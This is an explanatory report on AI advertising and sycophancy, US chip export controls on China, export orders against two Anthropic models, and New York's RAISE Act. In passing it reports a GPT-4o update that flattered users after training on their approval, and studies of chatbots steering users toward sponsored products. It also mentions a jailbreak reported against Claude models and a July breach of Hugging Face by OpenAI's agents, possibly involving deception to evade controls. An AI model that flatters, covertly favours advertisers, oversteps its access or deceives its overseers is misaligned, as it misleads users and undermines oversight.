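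With a fixed monthly subscription, every additional message costs the developer money, so the developer has no direct reason to prolong conversations. A business customer that pays by usage brings in more revenue when it uses more, but it also sees how much it is spending. Neither arrangement stops a company from collecting data. Engadget reports that Anthropic trains on consumers' chats unless they opt out, and that Microsoft, which sells subscriptions to its Copilot assistant, may use chats for advertising even after a user opts out of training.

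A developer with subscribers also wants people to like its assistant, and this can make a model worse even without advertising. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It sometimes encouraged people's anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. Tests with a small group of users had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

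The episode is evidence about training on user approval. Advertising did not cause it, since ChatGPT had no ads until more than nine months later. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.6 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the reward is a weighted average of the two scores, training favours flattery once approval has more than 40% of the weight. Rewarding ad clicks or longer conversations could distort training in the same way. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o quickly because users noticed the flattery and complained, but a slight preference for an advertiser's products would be much harder to notice.

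### Whether people notice ads inside answers

OpenAI keeps ads outside ChatGPT's answers, but researchers have tested chatbots that put ads inside them. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used chatbots built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. Some of the chatbots promoted products in their answers, almost eight times per conversation on average, and some of these chatbots displayed a "sponsored" icon.

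In the groups shown ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. About half of those shown the icon labelling the ads said they had not noticed it. There were roughly 60 people in the groups with the icon, which gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Even with that margin, the label clearly failed for many of them. Across all groups, including those without ads, 67% of people expressed trust in the chatbot.

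Participants trusted GPT-4o more than GPT-3.5, and more of them described being influenced by its answers. This suggests that better models could make advertising more persuasive. However, the researchers judged influence from participants' comments, not from purchases, and included cases where the chatbot had only offered a new point of view.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) examines models' behaviour by repeating earlier experiments in which a chatbot's operator tells it to favour sponsored products. The researchers tested ten open-source models and two from OpenAI, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. For the open-source models, the main result was close to the original, so the tendency to follow such instructions is not confined to the models in the first study. A short request from the user for a comparison table could prevent the sponsored recommendation.

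However, users would ask for a table only if they suspected a problem, and many participants in the other experiment did not recognise the ads. The models were also following instructions that OpenAI says it does not give ChatGPT. The experiments show that ads inside answers would be easy to introduce and hard to notice, but they are not evidence that OpenAI has introduced them.

### Agents that buy for their users

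A personal agent can complete a purchase that a chatbot would only recommend, so the user may never see the alternatives. Suppose two shops sell the same coat, one for $100 with a 5% commission for the agent's developer and the other for $104 with a 10% commission. The developer earns $5.00 from the cheaper shop and $10.40 from the other. If the agent chooses the more expensive shop, the user pays $4 more and the developer earns $5.40 more.

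Max von Thun directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly organisation. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, he warns of such commissions. He also argues that an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank is much harder to leave than a chatbot, because the user would have to teach a new agent the same preferences and reconnect every account. He wants laws that make it easy to switch agents and require agents to act in their users' interests.

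Agents could also help buyers. An agent can compare hundreds of offers, and banner ads don't influence it unless its developer wants them to. OpenAI offers its agent, Dots, to paying subscribers, so it can earn money from Dots without commissions. But OpenAI has also begun testing agents that businesses sponsor, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). If a user's agent negotiated with a shop's agent and OpenAI supplied both, OpenAI would be serving two customers with opposite interests.

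So far, only 6% of consumers are comfortable letting an AI agent complete a purchase, according to research by the marketing company Klaviyo, reported in Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026). Klaviyo sells AI tools to shops, so it had little reason to understate the figure.

### Access for people who cannot pay

OpenAI defends advertising as a way to give more people access to capable AI. Only about 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Without ads, OpenAI might have to give nonpaying users fewer messages or a weaker model. Someone who cannot afford a subscription may reasonably prefer an assistant with ads to a worse one without them.

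So far, investors pay for most of what OpenAI's customers don't cover. Advertising at $3 billion a year brings in $750 million a quarter, about 7% of OpenAI's $10.9 billion operating loss in the third quarter. Advertisers tend to pay least to reach people with little money to spend, so advertising gives a company less reason to serve the people who most need free access. In a December memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff to favour a region with more expected revenue over one with more users if the cost was the same. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026) reports that he also promised to keep the free version.

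### How to check that ads do not influence answers

The defence is much weaker if advertisers influence the answers, and OpenAI says they do not. That promise can be checked only if it covers more than where ads appear on the screen. The model should have no information about who is advertising when it writes an answer. OpenAI should also keep clicks and advertising revenue out of training rewards and out of its decisions about which model versions to release.

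An outside auditor could test part of this by asking ChatGPT the same 10,000 shopping questions with the advertising system on and off. If an advertiser's brand appeared in 20% of answers with the system off, chance alone would rarely make the figure with it on differ by more than about 1.1 percentage points. A larger difference would suggest that the advertising system was influencing the answers.

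This test would miss any influence from training, because a model that had learned to favour advertisers would do so even with the system off. To detect this influence, an auditor would need to see OpenAI's training rewards and the reasons for its release decisions. An outsider could instead check whether ChatGPT recommends businesses more often after they start advertising, compared with similar businesses that don't. But recommendations could also rise because a business launched a better product when it started advertising.

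OpenAI reports that measures of users' trust have not fallen since it introduced ads. But participants in the study *Ads that Talk Back* often failed to recognise advertising inside answers, so trust could remain high even if the answers had changed.

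## US chip export controls and China's AI developers

A government can count the chips that leave its territory, while outsiders can rarely inspect how a company trains its models. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the advanced chips that Chinese AI developers can buy. If controlling computing power gives control over AI, those developers should have fallen far behind.

### Why governments can regulate chips

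In a 2024 paper that Akimitsu cites, Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is unusually easy to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and comes from very few suppliers. A large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town. A seller can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and rate their speed. Because few companies design and make chips, rules for those companies affect almost every buyer.

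These advantages are greatest for new chips in large data centres. Once a distributor has resold a few hundred chips abroad, officials may lose track of them.

The US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. A chip above the threshold needs a licence, and the government can decide in advance to refuse most applications. The current rules for China also limit memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory:

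| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | US policy on sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The limits for case-by-case review are a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 and a bandwidth of 6,500, just above the figures for AMD's chip. A fixed threshold is easy to check, but it encourages companies to design chips that fall just below it.

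### From the first controls to the diffusion rule

The October 2022 US export rules applied to chips that were fast at processing data and at exchanging it with other chips. Nvidia soon began selling China the H800, which processed data as fast as the H100 but exchanged it more slowly. A year later, officials tightened the rules to stop such designs and extended them to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese companies' operations abroad, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had much less processing power but kept fast memory, which is especially useful for running finished models.

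In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted buyers and small orders. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips went to foreign data centres used by Chinese AI companies, as Reuters reported in AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

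### The reversals over the H20 and H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20 as well. It let sales resume that August after Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China.

In December 2025 Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the much more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25%. It collects this as a tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain this route.

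In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, set the terms for chip sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires exporters to certify that these sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers. An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. China may receive at most half as many units of a product as American customers have received, so if Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s in the US, it could send China up to 400,000.

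In November a committee of the House of Representatives disclosed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Most never reached the companies' data centres, because Beijing wanted the companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

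Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter ending in October. If that sum covered all of the estimated 600,000 chips, each would have cost $4,000, far below the usual price of such a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of those sales or the estimate is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

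### Where Nvidia's interests and security conflicted

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for these sales for years. He argued that AI around the world should run on American technology and that excluding American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors. Kate Koren, a former Commerce official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang were "key drivers" of the case for selling to China. Nvidia also sought permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips there, but Trump did not grant it, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

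Huang's argument could be correct even though it benefits Nvidia, but the company also had a part in writing the conditions for its own sales. Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told lawmakers in December 2026 that the Commerce Department had shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia early that year. Nvidia asked Alibaba and ByteDance for comments and passed those comments on to the government. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the department adopted any of their changes. Consulting buyers can make a rule more practical, but these conditions were supposed to protect the United States from some of those buyers. Alibaba, which is on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military, was approved for thousands of chips.

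The government's share of sales creates another conflict of interest, because the government loses money if it refuses a licence on security grounds. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of chips would raise up to $600 million in a quarter.

Officials also disagreed about Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it diverted some of them to China, which Megaspeed denies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four agencies had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed but the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports of an affair with a woman who had run Megaspeed. Later that month, the department blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates on the day Nvidia reinstated him (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

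Direct sales to China mattered less to Nvidia than this lobbying suggests. Licensed H200s brought in under 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). Sales to foreign data centres with Chinese customers were worth far more. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that restrictions on those data centres could reduce Nvidia's revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia replied that it expected no loss because it had more orders than it could fill. If so, it can sell those chips to other buyers, and its commercial case against the controls is mainly long-term.

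### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not import. The Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no hardware or software. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such remote access provided 24% of China's AI computing power.

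The new rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence or face future restrictions. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the recipient is a US company.

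The threshold of 12 million is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, at 15,800 each. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among data centres that function as one system. They must also count capacity that an approved customer uses to train a model for a Chinese company. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so a Chinese social network can still rent chips to rank videos, but not to generate them.

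The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The bureau had supported a bill that would have given it power over remote access, but Congress did not pass the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law permits every part of the rule.

### DeepSeek's training cost

DeepSeek seemed to show in late 2024 that the controls could not work. Its V3 model performed close to leading American models, and DeepSeek put the cost of training it at only $5.6 million. It calculated this by multiplying 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time by an assumed rent of $2 per hour.

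DeepSeek said its cost figure for V3 covers only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The run used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in chips over its history. The later reasoning model R1 reportedly took only $294,000 of additional training, but it was built on V3, so DeepSeek had already paid for most of the work.

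The low cost of the final run still matters for export controls. A common approximation of the operations needed to train a model is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active for each piece of text and D is the number of pieces, called tokens. V3 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so C was about 3.3 × 10^24. That is a thirtieth of the 10^26 operations at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights. Even 760 H100s, the amount of rented capacity that the new rule allows without a licence, could repeat the run in about five months. No plausible limit on chips would prevent China from training a model of this size.

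### How many chips Chinese companies have

Chinese companies owned 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 1 million H100-equivalents, which was less than OpenAI alone was using. Epoch AI added Nvidia's reported Chinese sales to all of Huawei's AI chips to get this estimate. The nearly 900,000 chips that Washington approved for export to China could have almost doubled the Chinese stock if they had all been H200s and Beijing had let them in.

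The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought another 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Its median estimate was 140,000. Huang said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but in March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro Computer.

The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open-weight models. The patterns suggest that developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, but this doesn't prove smuggling, because a company could have rented the chips legally in another country.

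Epoch AI's count puts China's share of world compute at about 5%. The Institute for Progress says rented chips make up 24% of China's compute. If that is right, and Epoch AI counts only the other 76%, including rented chips raises China's share to only about 6.6%. Large-scale smuggling would raise it further.

### How far Chinese models lag behind

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than one would expect from these numbers. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models from any country were about three months behind the best closed models on average. Meta's American models probably account for some of the difference between the two estimates, because they were among the strongest open-weight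 models for part of that period.

A seven-month gap is surprisingly small. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of performance to a third each year. A developer that had half the compute but was otherwise equal would reach that level 12 × log(2)/log(3) months later, or about seven and a half. With a tenth of the compute, it would be just over two years behind. Chinese developers therefore probably have other ways to catch up. They can concentrate their chips on a few models, learn from published research or train on American models' answers. Benchmarks may also understate the gap if developers train their models to do well on them.

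A developer whose model matches a rival's test results can still do less with it if it has fewer chips. One million H100-equivalents could in principle support hundreds of V3-sized training runs at once, but the same chips also have to serve users and run research experiments. If one chip can run ten AI agents, a country that can spare 100,000 chips can run a million agents, and one that can spare a million chips can run ten million. The second country can automate more research and serve more businesses with the same model.

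Chip controls are better at limiting how widely a country can use AI than at denying it a particular capability. A military unit might need only a few servers to run one model that searches for software vulnerabilities, but an army would need far more to analyse video from thousands of drones continuously.

### Whether the controls slow China or speed up its chip industry

Chinese companies' efforts to get around the controls are the best evidence that the controls hurt them. They would have little reason to rent chips in Malaysia or pay smugglers if domestic chips were as good and plentiful. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Restrictions on chipmaking equipment also make Nvidia's products harder to replace, because Huawei's suppliers cannot buy ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines.

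Enforcement has been too weak to show how much the controls could achieve. Reuters reported that a Chinese university with close links to the army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Mint that the rule on rented chips would be a "pretty big shift" even with half-hearted enforcement.

Opponents of the controls argue that they gave China a reason to do without American chips. Chinese companies that could no longer rely on Nvidia became customers for Huawei, which used the revenue to develop better chips. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s shows how committed it now is to replacing American chips, and it weakens Huang's claim that renewed sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia. But China had wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so the controls could at most have accelerated the effort.

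The chip shortage also encouraged Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek wrote software for V3 that reduced the delays caused by the H800's slow connections, then published its methods for anyone to use. A method that halves the compute a task requires effectively doubles everyone's chips, so a developer with ten times as many chips still has ten times the capacity. Efficiency helps China reach older capabilities sooner, but it doesn't remove the American advantage in scale.

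The controls may make the race more dangerous even if they work. A larger lead gives American developers more time for precautions, as in the race model, but a lead over China doesn't stop them from competing with each other. China can also retaliate. Under the truce of 2025, the Trump administration held off new technology restrictions in return for a steady supply of critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. After the November rule, Beijing threatened unspecified countermeasures.

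So far the controls have probably reduced the amount of AI China can run more than the quality of its best models. This supports a limited version of the claim about compute. The United States can influence how much AI China has, but it has not been able to control whether Chinese companies build capable models.

### Countries that depend on foreign chips

Most countries have far less control over compute than China does. In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu distinguish where a data centre is, which country's company runs it and which country's company designed its chips. They found that the largest public cloud providers offered AI chips in just over 30 countries. Many of those countries host data centres that foreign companies run with American chips.

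Malaysia shows why hosting data centres alone gives a government little power. The Malaysian government has jurisdiction over the buildings and can require their owners to report chip imports and electricity use. But the US government can decide which customers the data centres may serve and whether they receive new chips. The November rule's exception for US companies makes it easier for American cloud providers than for local ones to expand in Malaysia.

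The Gulf states have tried to gain influence by offering money, land and energy. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts, more than twice what OpenAI's data centres used at the end of that year. In November 2025 the US government approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips, or the equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals required both companies to meet security and reporting conditions.

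These deals give the Gulf more compute but not independence from the United States. American companies are to run much of the Abu Dhabi campus. The November 2026 rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to the Emirates unless every organisation involved in the transaction is preapproved, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Washington can influence future purchases by changing which organisations are preapproved.

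### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The United States has also applied export controls directly to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

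The reason remains disputed, partly because the department did not publish its letter. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that an Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that models already on the market would do the same. Another account, from a single source, attributed the order partly to fears that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this.

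In late June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected companies and agencies, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

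Export law is poorly suited to AI models that people use remotely. A company that ships a chip or sends a file has clearly transferred something, but when a person abroad asks Claude a question, the weights stay in Anthropic's data centres and only the answer crosses the border. The diffusion rule would have controlled the weights of closed models, but Commerce dropped this general control in the November rule, five months after it had restricted two models by letter, without public consultation.

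The order took effect much faster than chip controls can. A Chinese company that already owns H800s can keep using them for years, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. Anthropic's foreign and American customers both lost access to Fable 5 because it ran on computers they did not control.

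## New York's RAISE Act and the uneven regulation of AI

The Commerce Department could take two of Anthropic's models offline with a letter, but no federal statute sets rules for how frontier developers manage dangerous models or what they must report when one gets out of control. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which changed a great deal between the legislature's vote in June 2025 and the final version in March 2026.

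### From the June 2025 bill to the final law

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with changes that the legislature still had to write into law. She signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026. The table compares the text that passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amendment that replaced it, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

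| | Passed in June 2025 | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Over 10^26 training operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 training operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Over $100 million spent on compute for frontier models | Over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
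| Release of a model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | No prohibition |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important deletion is the ban on releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A large developer must now publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model. The state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, so the framework effectively sets the limit, and developers have a reason to promise little. A company can drop a promise, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

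New York also gave up some access to information. The June text let the attorney general read a developer's safety protocol almost in full and required test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Under the final version, developers may remove trade secrets and withhold the complete document. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, the version introduced in March 2025, had a section on employees' rights and protections that was no longer in the June text.

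Other changes made the law stricter. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also register, name their main owners if they are privately held, and pay for the office that supervises them.

The penalties are small compared with the revenue of the companies they are meant to deter. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million every eight minutes. Even the $30 million penalty in the June text would have equaled only about four hours of its revenue. A developer that failed to register would owe $1,000 a day on top of its share of the office's costs.

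The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly the state will enforce it. DIGIT, the new office within the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will test AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks.

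### Whether developers would have to report incidents like those of 2026

The June text's broad definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, provided in either case that the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would almost certainly have qualified.

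Under the final version, a loss of control or the theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had used deception to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could argue either side, particularly since the law exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. The short 72-hour deadline doesn't help if a developer can reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report.

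This weakness came from California. The definitions in that state's law, SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, match New York's almost word for word. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators there had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in harm. The federal law proposed in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* is broader in this respect, as it would count loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not it injures anyone.

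New York will exempt the incident reports from public records requests. Starting in 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual summary that does not identify companies, so the public may still first learn about a breach from the developer or a victim.

### Lobbying and the campaign against Alex Bores

The changes to the bill's text are documented, but their causes are less certain. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that they followed pressure from the technology industry. Gounardes claimed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) that large technology companies had spent millions lobbying against the bill. Neither account shows which company asked for which change, or why Hochul agreed.

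Hochul could also have wanted New York's law to match California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the $500 million revenue threshold is identical to California's and that the amendment may make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. A wish to match California explains the wording of the definitions better than a separate negotiation over each would. Industry could still have influenced the amendment, because companies had also pressed for a weaker law in California and could easily have benefited again by asking New York to copy the result.

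After the legislature passed the bill, Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future, a political committee that supports the AI industry, spent more than $8 million against him. Its funders include the venture capital firm a16z, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that groups favouring AI safety spent more than $19 million to support him. Over $13 million of this came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network that Transformer describes as indirectly funded by Anthropic.

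Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most votes counted. The result is weak evidence that money for regulation achieved little. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, but Lasher also had at least $10 million in backing from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, which brings the outside money on the two sides close to equal. Lasher was also endorsed by the retiring congressman and by Hochul, whose policy director he had been.

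The effect of the attacks is hard to isolate. Bores's chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him news coverage and donations, so they may have helped him even though he lost. They could still discourage other politicians from sponsoring similar laws, which was the apparent aim, but measuring that would require knowing which bills politicians decided not to introduce.

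Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months before the primary, so the primary cannot have influenced the Act itself, but the committee's November announcement could have, because she was still deciding what to sign.

Regulatory capture occurs when a law or an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The RAISE Act's weaker penalties and lack of a ban on dangerous releases fit this description, but its lower casualty threshold and reports on internal use do not. The act's heaviest duties apply only to large companies, so it also differs from the version of capture that R Street Institute warned about, in which large companies use regulation to keep out newcomers. The industry was also divided, since money linked to OpenAI and money linked to Anthropic supported opposite sides in the same primary.

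### The federal effort to override state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, but this normally requires an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Donald Trump then tried to limit those laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, he signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some federal broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

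The Federal Trade Commission followed in July 2026 with a proposed policy statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). By the end of November, no court had settled the question. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the New York and California laws as possible prime targets for a federal challenge.

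Federal pressure has a clearer connection to changes in state law than the campaign spending does. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced it with a weaker law that mainly requires notice. In Utah, a bill much like the RAISE Act had cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then sent the state Senate's Republican majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", which later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). This sequence does not prove that the letter killed the bill, but the letter is direct evidence that the White House tried to stop it. Utah's voters didn't seem to mind the bill, since its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in June with 69.5% of the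 vote.

Congress has also moved closer to the states' position. In June 2026 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill they introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

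### The arguments for and against a single national rule

Companies that operate nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than 50. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, gives the example of state laws on online safety. Some require a service to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information it would need to do so, so a company cannot comply with all of them by following the strictest. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also reports Schruers's warning that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult.

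Suppose complying with each of ten state laws costs $2 million. The total of $20 million would be 4% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 0.03% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. Such fixed costs favour large companies, as does the fixed cost of training a model.

However, this argument is much weaker for the RAISE Act than for state AI laws in general. Critics of the bill said New York had more than 9,000 start-ups, but *RTFB the RAISE Act* replies that none of them would have had to do anything. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also finds that all three states' frontier laws include transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The laws differ mainly in strictness. California allows 15 days for an incident report, so a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline will usually meet California's too. Illinois adds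 independent audits, which a developer can commission once and use everywhere.

The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is additional tax revenue from faster AI adoption that the group's own economist assumed. The figure is more a forecast of economic growth than an estimate of what companies spend complying with state laws.

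The main objection to pre-emption is that Congress could remove the states' rules without replacing them. Executive orders and lawsuits can weaken a state law but cannot create a duty to report incidents. Even a temporary freeze could last longer than the conditions that justified it. Fiefia said of the three-year proposal, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." A three-year freeze that began when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would have lasted until March 2026, preventing states from adopting rules for AI agents as they developed.

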